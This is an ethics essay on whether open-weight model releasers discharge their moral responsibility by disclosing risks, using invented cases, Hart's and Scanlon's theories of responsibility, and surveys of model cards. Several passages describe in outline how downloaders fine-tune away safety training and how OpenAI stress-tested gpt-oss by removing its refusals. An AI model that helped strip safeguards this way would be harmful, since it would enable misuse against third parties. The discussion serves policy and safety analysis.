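# Whether Disclosing Known Risks Discharges an Open-Weight Releaser's Moral Responsibility

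## What the disclosure argument says

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The releaser is the person or organisation that publishes those parameters, also called weights. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek have all released such models. Releases usually come with documentation in which the company lists known risks, and sometimes admits that others will be able to remove the model's safeguards. Some people who download these models will cause harm with them, either deliberately or through carelessness. The disclosure argument says that those people are responsible for the harm and the releaser is not, because the releaser was honest about the risks and they chose to go ahead.

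### What releasing weights involves

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to copy, whereas the developer of a closed model keeps them on its own servers and lets people send requests through a website or a programming interface. People often call open-weight models "open source", but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most of their developers withhold the training code and data. Someone who downloads the model can therefore run and alter it but has to rely on the developer's account of how it was made.

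A releaser cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. It can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anybody install it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published in August 2025 and that people were soon downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no way to reverse that release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters many casual misusers, but copies on private machines remain. Some releases don't depend on a hosting site. A 2024 report by NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications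 and information policy, gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which published one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point of control.

The releaser also cannot see what people do with the model, because users run it on their own machines. That privacy is as useful to a criminal as it is to a hospital or bank with confidential records. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, acknowledges that developers lose the ability to monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a given misuse to its source.

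Safeguards are the training or filtering that developers add to stop a model from producing harmful output. A user who has the weights can leave out any separate filter and use further training, known as fine-tuning, to undo the safety training. Casper and colleagues note that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most misusers do not need the skill to do this themselves, because one capable team can publish a version without safeguards for everyone else. Even fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safety training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats open-weight misuse as a shared international concern for these reasons.

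Developers have some defences that last longer. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing harmful material from the training data can prevent malicious fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards, though it may also remove some of the model's useful abilities. But a releaser has to do this, and almost everything else it can do about later harm, before publishing the model. The moral question is therefore largely about the decision to release and what the releaser knew when it made that decision.

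### The model card, the usage policy and the licence

Caveats, which warn of a risk or disclaim responsibility for it, appear in three documents. The model card describes the model's technical details, intended uses and test results, including results from tests in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. The acceptable-use policy lists what users may not do with the model. The licence permits users to copy, change and redistribute the model, sometimes on conditions, and usually disclaims any warranty.

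OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and its smaller sibling with a model card, a usage policy and Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past refusals, or train them directly for harm, and that OpenAI would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. It tells developers that they might need extra safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's own products, and that other parties will make their own decisions about safety. These warnings are very candid, but OpenAI did not rely on them alone. Before release, its staff fine-tuned the larger model for biological and cyber misuse, as an attacker might, and concluded that even this version did not reach the capability level that the company classes as "High".

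In practice, a usage policy is only slightly stronger than a warning, because a ban that the releaser cannot enforce is mostly a statement of what the releaser would prefer. NTIA observes that restrictions on use can be hard to enforce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence expressly prohibited. People who upload modified copies of a model also tend to leave out the restrictions.

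### Two invented cases

In an invented case, a company publishes an image model. The company explains in the model card that the model refuses to make sexual pictures of real people, that further training can remove this refusal, and that some users will probably try. The usage policy forbids such pictures. A man downloads the model, removes the safeguard, makes a sexual fake of Ruth, a former colleague, and sends it around their old office. Ruth has never heard of the model, the company or the card. This type of misuse is familiar. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

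Another company publishes a language model and states in the model card that it has not tested the model for judging people, that the model's rankings may be unreliable, and that nobody should use it for employment decisions without further testing. Staff at a haulage firm ignore the card and build a filter for job applications on top of the model. The filter rejects Karim, who meets every requirement for the post. He does not know that the firm used a model to screen his application, let alone who released it.

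Ruth and Karim are both third parties, people affected by a model they neither downloaded nor chose to use. The man in Ruth's case intended the harm, but the haulage firm intended none. The firm is a deployer, meaning that it built the model into a service or ran it for others. Both releasers disclosed every serious risk they knew of, which is a generous assumption because the quality of real documentation varies a good deal.

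### What "responsible" can mean

To ask whether the releasers are responsible for what happened to Ruth and Karim is to ask several things at once. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart separated them in the 1960s with a story about a sea captain, which Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, retell. The captain gets drunk and wrecks his ship. A court convicts him of criminal negligence, and his employer has to pay for the lost lives and property. *Hart on Responsibility* lists the four senses that Hart drew out:

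- **Role:** as captain, he had the ship's safety in his charge.
- **Cause:** his drinking is part of the explanation of the wreck.
- **Capacity:** he could understand what he was doing and control it.
- **Liability:** he may rightly face blame or punishment for it.

The employer paid although it was not at the helm, and its payment did not clear the captain. One party can therefore become liable without reducing another's liability.

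Rubel and colleagues hold that a person is morally liable for an outcome only if they also have role, causal and capacity responsibility for it. Role responsibility includes general duties that everyone has, such as taking care with dangerous machinery, and capacity responsibility includes having access to the relevant facts. Causation alone is not enough, although *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) treats it as necessary for moral responsibility. The paper also assumes that individuals and the people who make up institutions have capacity, so being a company does not exempt a releaser from responsibility.

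Applied to Ruth's case, this means that the releaser's candour also weakens its defence, because the card is good evidence that it foresaw misuse of exactly this sort. Publishing the model partly explains the fake, along with the man's own act, and the releaser can no longer plead ignorance. It may still plead that it had no control over what the man did, but it gave up that control knowingly. The captain also had little control by the time the ship struck, and that doesn't excuse him, because he chose to drink. The comparison is imperfect, since nobody else's free choice came between the drinking and the wreck.

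Hart's list is incomplete. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, objects that Hart put too much weight on blame and too little on the more basic ability to answer for oneself by giving a justification or an excuse. Answerability, a related idea, means that others may rightly demand an account of a person's action and its results. The legal philosopher Antony Duff, in *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), gives the example of a driver who damages your parked car. You would not blame the driver straight away, but you would expect an explanation, and you could fairly criticise a driver who shrugged and walked off. The explanation may remove all blame, for example if the driver swerved to avoid a child or the steering of a well-maintained car failed without warning. Even then, the driver was answerable and met the demand by explaining what happened.

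On this account, Ruth may ask the releaser why it published a model that it knew people could use in such ways. A company that replies "We warned of this in the card" accepts that her question was fair. Disclosure could therefore show at most that the releaser has a good enough answer, not that it owed her no answer.

### What it takes to discharge a responsibility

"Discharge" is as ambiguous as "responsible". Sometimes it means fulfilling one duty among several. A landlord who tells a tenant that the boiler is leaking gas has discharged the duty to warn but still has to fix the boiler. An honest model card plainly fulfills the duty to warn, and public bodies ask for such disclosure. According to Özcan and colleagues, the European Union's voluntary code for general-purpose AI encourages developers to document open models clearly and tell downstream users about risks. A Chinese standards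 committee, TC260, has also called on providers to tell users about the risks and security responsibilities that come with a downloaded model.

People also speak of discharging a responsibility when they pass it to someone else, as a night nurse hands over patients to the day shift. Tse and colleagues write that open-weight models shift the burden of managing risk downstream to users and communities. That correctly describes who can still act, but it does not follow that moral responsibility shifts too. Their framework leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a model for harmful purposes, which Bengio and colleagues also call unclear. A nurse's handover works because the incoming nurse has agreed to take the patients and is competent to look after them, whereas someone can download a model without agreeing to manage its risks or being competent to do so.

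In its most demanding meaning, discharging a responsibility is doing all that it requires, so that nobody harmed has a justified complaint. The disclosure argument needs this meaning because its conclusion is supposed to hold against Ruth and Karim. Much of the argument's appeal may come from confusing this meaning with a weaker one. An honest card clearly fulfils a duty to inform, and it is easy to take "the releaser has done its duty" to mean "nobody can complain".

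### The argument in steps

1. The releaser disclosed every serious risk it knew of.
2. Whoever takes up the model after that accepts those risks.
3. If the takers accepted the risks, nobody harmed has a complaint against the releaser.
4. So disclosure discharges the releaser's responsibility.

This is a blunter reconstruction of the argument than most releasers would give. Its conclusion is only that Ruth and Karim have no complaint against the company that published the weights. It doesn't affect Ruth's complaint against the man who made the fake or Karim's against the haulage firm.

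The argument is valid, so an objector must show that one of its three premises is false. The premise that the releaser disclosed what it knew is a factual claim about a particular release, and it is true in both invented cases. The premise that takers accept the risks depends on inferring what people agreed to from what they could have read. The haulage firm's staff never looked at the card, so a defender has to say that they accepted its warnings anyway. The premise about complaints covers everyone the model harms, not only those who took it. A more modest premise, that takers who accepted a risk cannot themselves complain when it comes about, would be much easier to defend, but it would not apply to Ruth and Karim, who did not take the model.

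### Why people find it attractive

The argument assumes that people who download a model can make their own decisions about how to use it. A releaser cannot foresee every use, and the people closest to a task often understand its dangers better than the releaser does. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the US developer Thinking Machines Lab, makes a related point in favour of openness itself, arguing that those who do a job know best what AI ought to do in it and should therefore have a direct hand in shaping the models they use. Downstream developers adapt open models to minority languages, legal drafting and medical note-taking. A releaser that had to bear full responsibility for each of these products would have reason to forbid most of them.

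Another worry is that if a careful model card earns its publisher no credit, and even serves as proof of what the publisher foresaw, a prudent company will write a vaguer one. This is a good reason to judge a candid releaser less harshly than a secretive one, but a weak reason to think that nobody has a legitimate complaint against the candid releaser.

The third attraction is research. Some work on how models function internally requires direct access to the weights, and outside researchers can use open models to check a developer's claims. Fewer companies would publish their weights if every later harm counted against them. This is a strong reason to release the weights, but it has little to do with the warning. A releaser that relied on it would be telling Ruth that the benefits to others justified the risk to her. That is a different answer from saying that it had disclosed the risk,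 and she could contest it on different grounds.

Several releasers already act as though a warning is not enough. Thinking Machines Lab calls indiscriminate release unsafe, and before publishing its Inkling models it ran its own tests, brought in four outside organisations and studied what malicious fine-tuning could make the models do. DeepSeek, which publishes most of its weights under the permissive MIT licence, issued a risk policy on 3 December 2026. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) says the policy includes restrictions on opening weights. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that approval to offer a model as an online service no longer includes approval to publish its weights. A company that withholds a model's weights because of its risks has decided that a frank model card would not make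 publishing them acceptable.

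## What counts as a known risk and as disclosing it

The disclosure argument begins with the premise that the releaser disclosed every serious risk it knew of. A company that never tests its model knows of few risks, so it can satisfy this premise with a very short model card. If a company spends months looking for dangers, it has much more to report and fails to satisfy the premise if it omits even one serious risk it found. Taken literally, the argument therefore favors careless companies over careful ones. A defender can avoid this result only by adding that releasers have a duty to investigate before they publish.

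### When ignorance is no excuse

Ignorance often excuses people. A host who serves peanuts to an allergic guest because the manufacturer left them off the label has done nothing wrong. The excuse fails if the guest had mentioned the allergy and the host didn't read a label that listed peanuts. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance, meaning ignorance that exists only because of an earlier failure for which the person is to blame.

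In the 1870s the philosopher W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship, talks himself out of them without an inspection and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The ship sinks. The owner sincerely believed the ship was sound, but Clifford held him responsible for the deaths because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. On this view, a company that publishes an untested model has done something wrong even if the model never hurts anyone.

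How much someone ought to find out about a risk depends on how bad the harm could be, whether they have reason to suspect it, how much money or effort finding out would take, and whether they could correct a mistake later. An open-weight releaser has reason to suspect harm and can correct very little after release. Bengio and colleagues accept that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but they worry about highly motivated attackers, who might also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to cover the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning.

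Every releaser knows that other people can remove its safeguards, but it has to run tests to learn how much harm the model could do without them. A general warning that the safeguards can be removed takes no effort, since a company can copy it from somebody else's model card.

It is less clear whether a releaser that failed to investigate is to blame only for that failure or also for the harm that followed. The more plausible view is that it is also to blame for the harm if the tests it skipped would probably have revealed the danger. If no feasible test would have revealed it, the releaser was still careless, but its carelessness made no difference to the victim.

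David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe" (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). A releaser's duty is therefore to look competently for risks. If it does so and still misses something, it has an excuse that a releaser that never looked does not have.

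### What OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b for misuse before releasing it, which is a good example of investigating first. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that developers of other recent open-weight models had estimated the danger by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests. That figure describes a version of the model that a serious attacker would not use.

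The OpenAI team instead tried to make its own model as dangerous as it could. Through training, it brought the model's refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without reducing the model's abilities. It also trained the model in biology and cybersecurity, using the company's most effective in-house methods. The team imagined an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

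The retrained model generally scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already placed below its "High" capability level. The two were about equal on a set of biology tests that OpenAI ran with the non-profit SecureBio. The retrained model was slightly more capable in biology than other companies' open-weight models. The extra training barely helped in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk but would not significantly advance what was already possible, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish.

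OpenAI was judging its own product. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get further. They add that they did not retrain the rival models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models, because a series of companies could each add a little and together reach a dangerous level. The study covered only two kinds of catastrophic misuse, so it would not have helped Karim, whom a filter for job applications wrongly rejected.

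Few other developers have reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025, and only gpt-oss's developer reported testing the model after hostile modification. They found no such report for any of the image and video models that earlier researchers had linked to deepfakes, the kind of misuse that harmed Ruth. Since that review, Thinking Machines Lab has studied malicious fine-tuning of its Inkling models. Casper and colleagues stress that developers may have run tests without mentioning them, but unreported tests don't help the people who download the models.

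### Developers who cannot afford the tests

Most developers could not repeat OpenAI's study. In *Responsible AI in the OSS*, Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues examined 456,545 usable models on Hugging Face as of June 2024 and found that individuals contributed nearly 88 percent of them. They note that thorough evaluation takes expertise and money, and may be beyond small teams of volunteers. If everyone had to match OpenAI before publishing, only rich companies could publish, and open-weight models would no longer do much to spread power.

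This is a good objection to a uniform duty, but the duty can vary with the model and the releaser's means. A student who adapts a small model to write recipes in Welsh has little to check beyond the effects of the change. The companies that train the most powerful models can usually afford to test them. The difficult case is a small team with a very capable model. Nobody can oblige the team to run tests it can't afford, but it doesn't have to publish the model, and it shouldn't do so without adequate testing. It could let a few outside researchers examine the model before releasing it to everyone.

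Developers sometimes leave risks unmeasured or undisclosed for reasons other than cost. For *Navigating Uncertainties*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 developers who document generative models on open platforms. One, at a startup, believed his company could measure bias and false statements in its models but said it was concentrating on efficiency first. Another asked why anyone would want to share their weaknesses.

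Others did not know how to begin. An academic developer explained that the people who build models are not necessarily trained to evaluate their risks. A developer with an ethics team had an easier time because the team tried to provoke the model into producing offensive content and then helped write the section on risks. Such expertise can be as scarce as money, and a developer who lacks it has a better excuse than one who prefers to advertise other results.

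### Four tests of adequate disclosure

A releaser that has investigated still has to tell people what it found. Disclosure is adequate only if it is specific, people can find it, its intended reader can understand it, and it accompanies modified copies of the model.

The warning "may generate harmful content" is not specific, because it is true of almost every language model. It cannot help anyone choose between two models or decide what to guard against. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites it as a disclaimer that gives no information about how the developer tested the model, what went wrong or under what conditions. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) lists others, including "makes mistakes" and "increases risk to users if used irresponsibly". One developer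 of a video model listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", without saying who this might harm.

A specific statement might read: "We gave the model 2,000 pairs of invented job applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In 9 percent of pairs it ranked the applicant with the foreign-sounding name lower. We tested only English applications for office jobs." The haulage firm that rejected Karim could have acted on that. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) similarly calls for evidence of the risk and a description of who might be affected and what has to happen for the harm to occur.

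Some developers already write like this. Tang and colleagues reproduce a model card whose developers tested for gender and racial bias by showing their model pictures of people and asking it to write each person's résumé, dating profile and arrest report. The developers also admitted that the model would offer a medical diagnosis if asked.

Very specific disclosure can help attackers, so a releaser should not publish instructions for removing its own safeguards. It can usually report what it found without explaining the method. Wallace and colleagues, for example, described their retraining only in outline and kept the retrained weights private.

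Readers also have to be able to find the warning. Chae and colleagues report that developers often bury safety information in a general description of the model. Alibaba's Qwen models made up about a fifth of the popular models in the study. Alibaba has a usage policy for them, but the model cards and licence terms do not mention it, so someone who downloads Qwen and reads everything that comes with it could still miss the policy.

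Some readers can understand more of a disclosure than others. Chae and colleagues argue that model cards are for technically capable people, who should cope better with long disclosures than ordinary consumers do with privacy notices. Tang and colleagues give some reason to doubt this. One developer in their study complained that model cards were too long, and another said that users skipped them and asked questions on Discord instead. They also found tables of test scores with little explanation of what the scores meant for any particular use. An engineer might work that out, but a manager who decides to use the model to filter job applications probably would not.

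The warning must also reach the many people who get a model from someone other than the original releaser. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and traced which ones developers had built from others. They found that model cards tended to get shorter from one generation to the next and to contain more template and automatically generated text. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) reports that about 60 percent of some 800,000 models had no card, or a card with no useful information about the model they came from.

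Redistributors can also pass on a warning that is no longer accurate. Tang and colleagues cite an industry study in which some fine-tuned models were 21 times more likely than the originals to produce toxic content, so the original model's test results may be badly misleading for a fine-tuned copy. The original releaser cannot control what others write about their copies, but it can state which version its results apply to and require redistributors to keep the model card. Chae and colleagues propose rewriting the Apache 2.0 licence so that the model card replaces the copyright notice, which redistributors already have to preserve.

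### What developers publish

Chae and colleagues examined the 500 models with the most downloads on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6 percent had a model card, 75.2 percent had fields about safety and 21.2 percent had a usage policy. The number of downloads explained less than 1 percent of the variation in how much safety documentation a model had. The developer mattered more, and Meta and Google generally covered more safety topics than Alibaba did for Qwen. A model's popularity is therefore no evidence that anyone has documented its risks, even though people might reasonably assume that somebody has checked a model with millions of users.

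These figures come partly from a keyword search, which makes them less reassuring than they look. The list includes "capabilities" among the terms for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, and "availability" among those for information security. A developer who boasts about a model's coding capabilities could therefore appear to have addressed weapons risks. The search also misses warnings that a developer put in a separate technical report.

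Documentation of risks is much rarer across Hugging Face as a whole. Chakraborti and colleagues found that developers had documented risks for only 2.2 percent of the 456,545 usable models, and had reported any evaluation for 15.9 percent. Rao and colleagues found sections on risk in 14 percent of 461,181 model cards from July 2024, but about 85 percent of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had never filled in the template. A similar share of all cards, about 2 percent, therefore had a risk section with real content. Many of these models are hobby projects that hardly anyone uses, which explains much of the gap between these results and those for the 500 most popular models.

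Chakraborti and colleagues also looked at 789 models that had competed on Hugging Face's main leaderboard for language models. More accurate models were less likely to have risk documentation, and the odds were about 53 percent lower for each standard deviation increase in accuracy. The finding fits the worry that competition draws attention away from safety, but it rests on only about 70 models with any risk documentation. The sample also excluded models whose developers had withheld the training data, which left out most of the well-known commercial ones.

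Chakraborti and colleagues found a more encouraging result in a larger sample of about 7,000 models. The odds that developers had documented risks were about two and a half times as high when they had reported an evaluation as when they had not. Testing may give developers something to disclose, or conscientious developers may do both. The researchers did not judge whether any of the risk sections were good enough.

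The interviews help explain why so many sections are empty. Some developers left the checking to downstream users. The developer at the startup had written in his documentation that anyone who wanted to know the model's quality should check it again in their own application. This is partly sensible, because the haulage firm was much better placed than the releaser to test the model on job applications. But another developer did not check his models for bias because he thought other people might be doing it. If publishers and users each leave the testing to the other, nobody does it. Tang and colleagues interviewed only 17 people, all in the United States or the European Union, so they can show that some developers reason this way, but not how many.

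### How often the premise is true

No one has measured how often releasers disclose every serious risk they know of. The surveys count only what developers wrote, so they can't show whether a developer who wrote nothing knew of any risks. Ignorance is a weaker defence when a risk is public knowledge, as many are. The publisher of an image model, for example, can know without testing it that people use such models to make sexual fakes. Rao and colleagues compared model cards with a public database of AI incidents and found that malicious use accounted for 22 percent of the recorded harms but only 4 percent of the risks that developers listed.

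Some developers do not disclose the risks they know about. One developer whom Tang and colleagues interviewed accepted that his model might treat men and women differently, but thought he did not need to report this because the training data was public. Readers would have had to analyse the data themselves to learn of the risk, although he could have described it in a sentence.

A fairer premise is that the releaser investigated as carefully as the danger warranted and disclosed the results in a way that passes the four tests. Few releasers can meet this standard, since only about 2 percent of models on Hugging Face have any substantial account of risks. The share is higher among the most popular models, but probably well below the 75.2 percent with safety fields, since a field may contain only a vague disclaimer. OpenAI comes close to meeting the standard with gpt-oss, at least for the two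 dangers it studied in depth.

The releasers in the invented cases also disclosed the risks fairly well. Both warned specifically of what happened, and the releaser in Karim's case admitted that it had not tested the model for that use. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to test them all, and a clear statement that a use is untested is a specific disclosure. The safety card that Chae and colleagues propose includes a space for such gaps.

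The disclosure argument fails if its premise is false, and the releaser then has to explain why it did not look for the risks or did not disclose them. If the premise is true, nobody can fairly accuse the releaser of hiding a danger or choosing not to find out about it. People who download the model then have a real opportunity to learn what risks they are accepting, although the haulage firm's staff had that opportunity and never opened the card.

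## Informed consent by those who download the model

The next premise of the disclosure argument is that anyone who adopts a model after its releaser has disclosed the risks accepts those risks. The haulage firm in Karim's case is a poor test of this, because its staff never opened the model card. Suppose instead that the manager who built the filter had read the whole card, including its warning not to use the model for hiring without further testing. He was in a hurry, so he switched the filter on without testing it. It rejected so many good drivers that the firm could not cover its routes and lost a contract with a supermarket.

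This manager is as clear a case as any of someone accepting the risks listed on a model card. That leaves open whether the firm can still complain to the releaser about the lost contract. Karim's complaint is separate, because the manager could not consent for him.

### The conditions of informed consent

Most of the thinking about informed consent comes from medicine. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, the doctrine became dominant there during the twentieth century and replaced the assumption that the doctor knows best. Writers on medical ethics often divide it into five elements. Another encyclopedia article, also called *Informed Consent*, lists them as disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent. The doctor explains the procedure, and a patient who is able to decide understands the explanation and freely agrees. The article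 also mentions polls in which most American doctors took informed consent to mean either a signed form or a disclosure. The disclosure argument can lead to the same mistake, because disclosure is only one of the five elements.

In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) say that informed consent can mean either that a person really authorises something or that the consent is effective under an institution's rules, for example because the patient has signed the right form. A patient who signs believing the form is for insurance has met the hospital's rule without authorising an operation.

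The manager's download meets most of the conditions for informed consent. The releaser disclosed the risk, and the manager is competent, since he is an adult who makes business decisions for a living. He acted voluntarily, because he could have asked a colleague to read the applications. His deadline put him under pressure, but that pressure came from his own firm, so the firm cannot blame the releaser for it.

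Understanding is less certain. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* holds that people must understand what they are authorising, as well as being competent and willing. However, Bromwich and Millum (2013) argue that consent can be valid even if the person has not understood everything the other party ought to disclose. The manager can therefore ignore the tables of test scores, but he must understand that the model may reject good applicants and that nobody knows how often. A patient who joins an early drug trial accepts a similarly unknown risk.

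Authorisation is the hardest condition of informed consent to find in a download. A surgeon needs permission because cutting someone open without it would violate that person's rights. The releaser didn't need the haulage firm's permission for anything, since it only published a file that the firm chose to run. The most the manager could do was give up the firm's right to complain if the model failed, as a climber does by signing a waiver at a climbing gym. An ordinary download involves no such waiver, and the manager may only have thought that the filter would probably work.

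### What a click on "Agree" records

Some releasers ask downloaders to confirm that they accept the terms. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre announced Apertus 1.5, a family of open-weight models, on 24 July 2026. To get the official copy from Hugging Face, people must log in, share an email address and username, and click "Agree" to confirm that they have read and accepted the licence and the acceptable-use policy, according to the download page, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*. In *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, published that October, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe this as a gate that records assent to the policy. They do not claim that their release practices are legally sufficient.

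The record is good evidence that someone with that account could have read both documents and claimed to have read them. It is much weaker evidence that the person read them, and no evidence that the person understood the documents or had the authority to accept terms for an employer.

The click also covers only the licence and the policy, not the risks in the model card. In the card that came with the release, the developers warned that the models' output might be inaccurate, illogical or biased, but they did not mention that users could remove the safeguards. In the technical report, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that further training can remove the models' safety behaviour. They also report that on one test of short factual questions, the smaller model gave false answers to about 72 percent and the larger model to about 60 percent. People who clicked "Agree" in July, before the developers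 had published these results, could not have taken them into account.

Many users never reach the gate that asks downloaders to accept the use policy. In *Apertus*, an online discussion of the first version, a commenter pointed out that people who receive a redistributed copy must comply with the Apache 2.0 licence but do not have to accept the use policy. *Apertus v1.5 8B Text*, one developer's text-only adaptation of Apertus 1.5, has a similar gate, but it grants access automatically to anyone who clicks. Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) invites people to chat with the smaller model without logging in.

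The contact details collected at the gate may be more useful than the downloader's agreement. Xu and colleagues note that the gate lets the developers send deployers updates. The developers cannot recall the model, but they can tell the people who downloaded the official copy about a fault.

### Consent as an act of will

Even if the manager never waived anything, the firm may have lost its complaint in some other way. In *Morality and Responsibility*, T. M. Scanlon (2025) distinguishes the responsibility that makes blame appropriate from "substantive" responsibility, which affects what people owe one another. The manager may deserve blame for skipping the tests, but that does not settle whether the releaser owes the firm anything.

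One answer is that consent itself has the power to remove a complaint. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon, 2013) introduces this view with someone who hurriedly clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms, then wonders whether they included a promise of half his income to Bill Gates. On this view, which Scanlon calls will-based, people have a basic moral power to give up a claim, and no further principle explains it. They use this power only if their choice expresses their will, so coercion or ignorance of the terms can invalidate their consent. The person in the example owes Gates nothing because he never meant to give him anything.

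Scanlon rejects this view because people can lose a claim without deciding to. He imagines that his gym is closing and its owners tell members that anything left in the lockers after 1 April will go to charity. He means to collect his shoes and tennis racquet but forgets. The gym's owners may still give his things away, though he never chose to part with them, because he had a fair chance to collect them. Similarly, a climber who signs a waiver while trying to impress a woman may not notice what he is signing. The waiver can still count if he should reasonably have understood it, depending on how much is at stake and how much of a burden it would be for others if such waivers were disregarded.

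Ordinary terms could therefore bind an Apertus user who only skimmed them, but surprising terms might not. The Apertus 1.0 use policy, as quoted in the online discussion, required the user to indemnify ETH Zurich and EPFL against third-party claims arising from the user's own use of the model. A large company's lawyers would expect such a clause, but it might surprise a student.

### Knowingly passing up the safe option

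The forfeiture view holds that people who knowingly passed up a chance to avoid a harm cannot complain about it, even if they never consented to it. The legal maxim *volenti non fit iniuria* ("a willing person suffers no wrong") expresses the same idea. Scanlon sets out the view with an example in his lectures *The Significance of Choice* (1988), then argues against it.

A town's officials have to dig up hazardous waste before it seeps into the water supply. They put up fences and signs, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and warn people by every available means to stay indoors. Some chemicals still escape and damage two people's lungs. One is a man who never heard the warnings and went for his usual walk. The other is a woman who heard them, became curious and climbed the fence to watch.

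The woman seems to have much less to complain about than the man. On the forfeiture view, this is because she knew of the danger and went anyway, not because she was foolish. Scanlon imagines another resident who weighs the danger and reasonably decides to keep working outside on a project she cares about deeply. She has no complaint either, because she also knew what she was choosing.

### The warning as one protection among others

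Scanlon thinks that whether the woman has a complaint depends on the choice the officials gave her, and that her decision has no special power to remove it. People have good reasons to want their lives to depend on their own choices. Choosing from a menu usually gets them a meal they like, choosing a present shows how they feel about someone, and having others choose for them can suggest that they are incompetent. But nobody wants the opportunity to breathe in toxic chemicals. The choice is valuable to the townspeople only because it helps them avoid the chemicals, which is also what the fences and covered trucks are for.

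On this value-of-choice view, a warning is one protection among several, and the question is whether the protections together were enough. The woman who climbed the fence knew of the danger and had all the other protections too, so she was in as good a position as she could ask for. The man on his walk was worse off because nothing he knew gave him a reason to stay indoors. He may still have no complaint, but only because the officials had already done all he could reasonably expect of them to reach him.

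The view also covers a resident who hears the warning, forgets it and goes out to exercise in his yard. He never decided to take a risk, but the officials gave him the choice.

### Curious and Walker

In *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*, the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve calls the woman Curious and the man Walker, and asks which of them the officials should protect if they cannot protect both. The officials can send everyone a standard warning, or spend more on each leaflet to make it frightening enough to keep even Curious at home. The frightening leaflets would reach fewer people, and Walker would not get one. Voorhoeve later adds a policy of covering the excavation, which makes the escaping particles much less harmful but again leaves too little money to warn everyone.

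| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Stays in and is unharmed | Visits the site and gets severe, incurable lung disease |
| Vivid Warning | Misses the warning and suffers equally severe, permanent harm | Stays in and is unharmed |
| Low Emissions | Misses the warning and coughs for a week | Stays in because there is nothing to see |

Most people would choose Inform Everyone over Vivid Warning, because Curious could have avoided the harm and Walker could not. Voorhoeve argues that Scanlon's view cannot explain this. If a warning is valuable only because it helps people avoid harm, it had no value for Curious, who visited the site because the warning made her curious. Scanlon answers that warnings help people in general, and that officials cannot be expected to investigate how every individual will react. Voorhoeve replies that officials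 do not need to, because they already know that the standard warning will attract somebody. Governments use the same kind of knowledge when they put pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

The forfeiture view easily explains the preference for Inform Everyone, but it gives the wrong result when the alternative is Low Emissions. On this view, Curious could not complain of a ruined lung because she knowingly took the risk, whereas Walker could complain of a week's cough. The officials would therefore have to choose Inform Everyone over Low Emissions. Voorhoeve rejects this because people also need some protection against their own bad choices.

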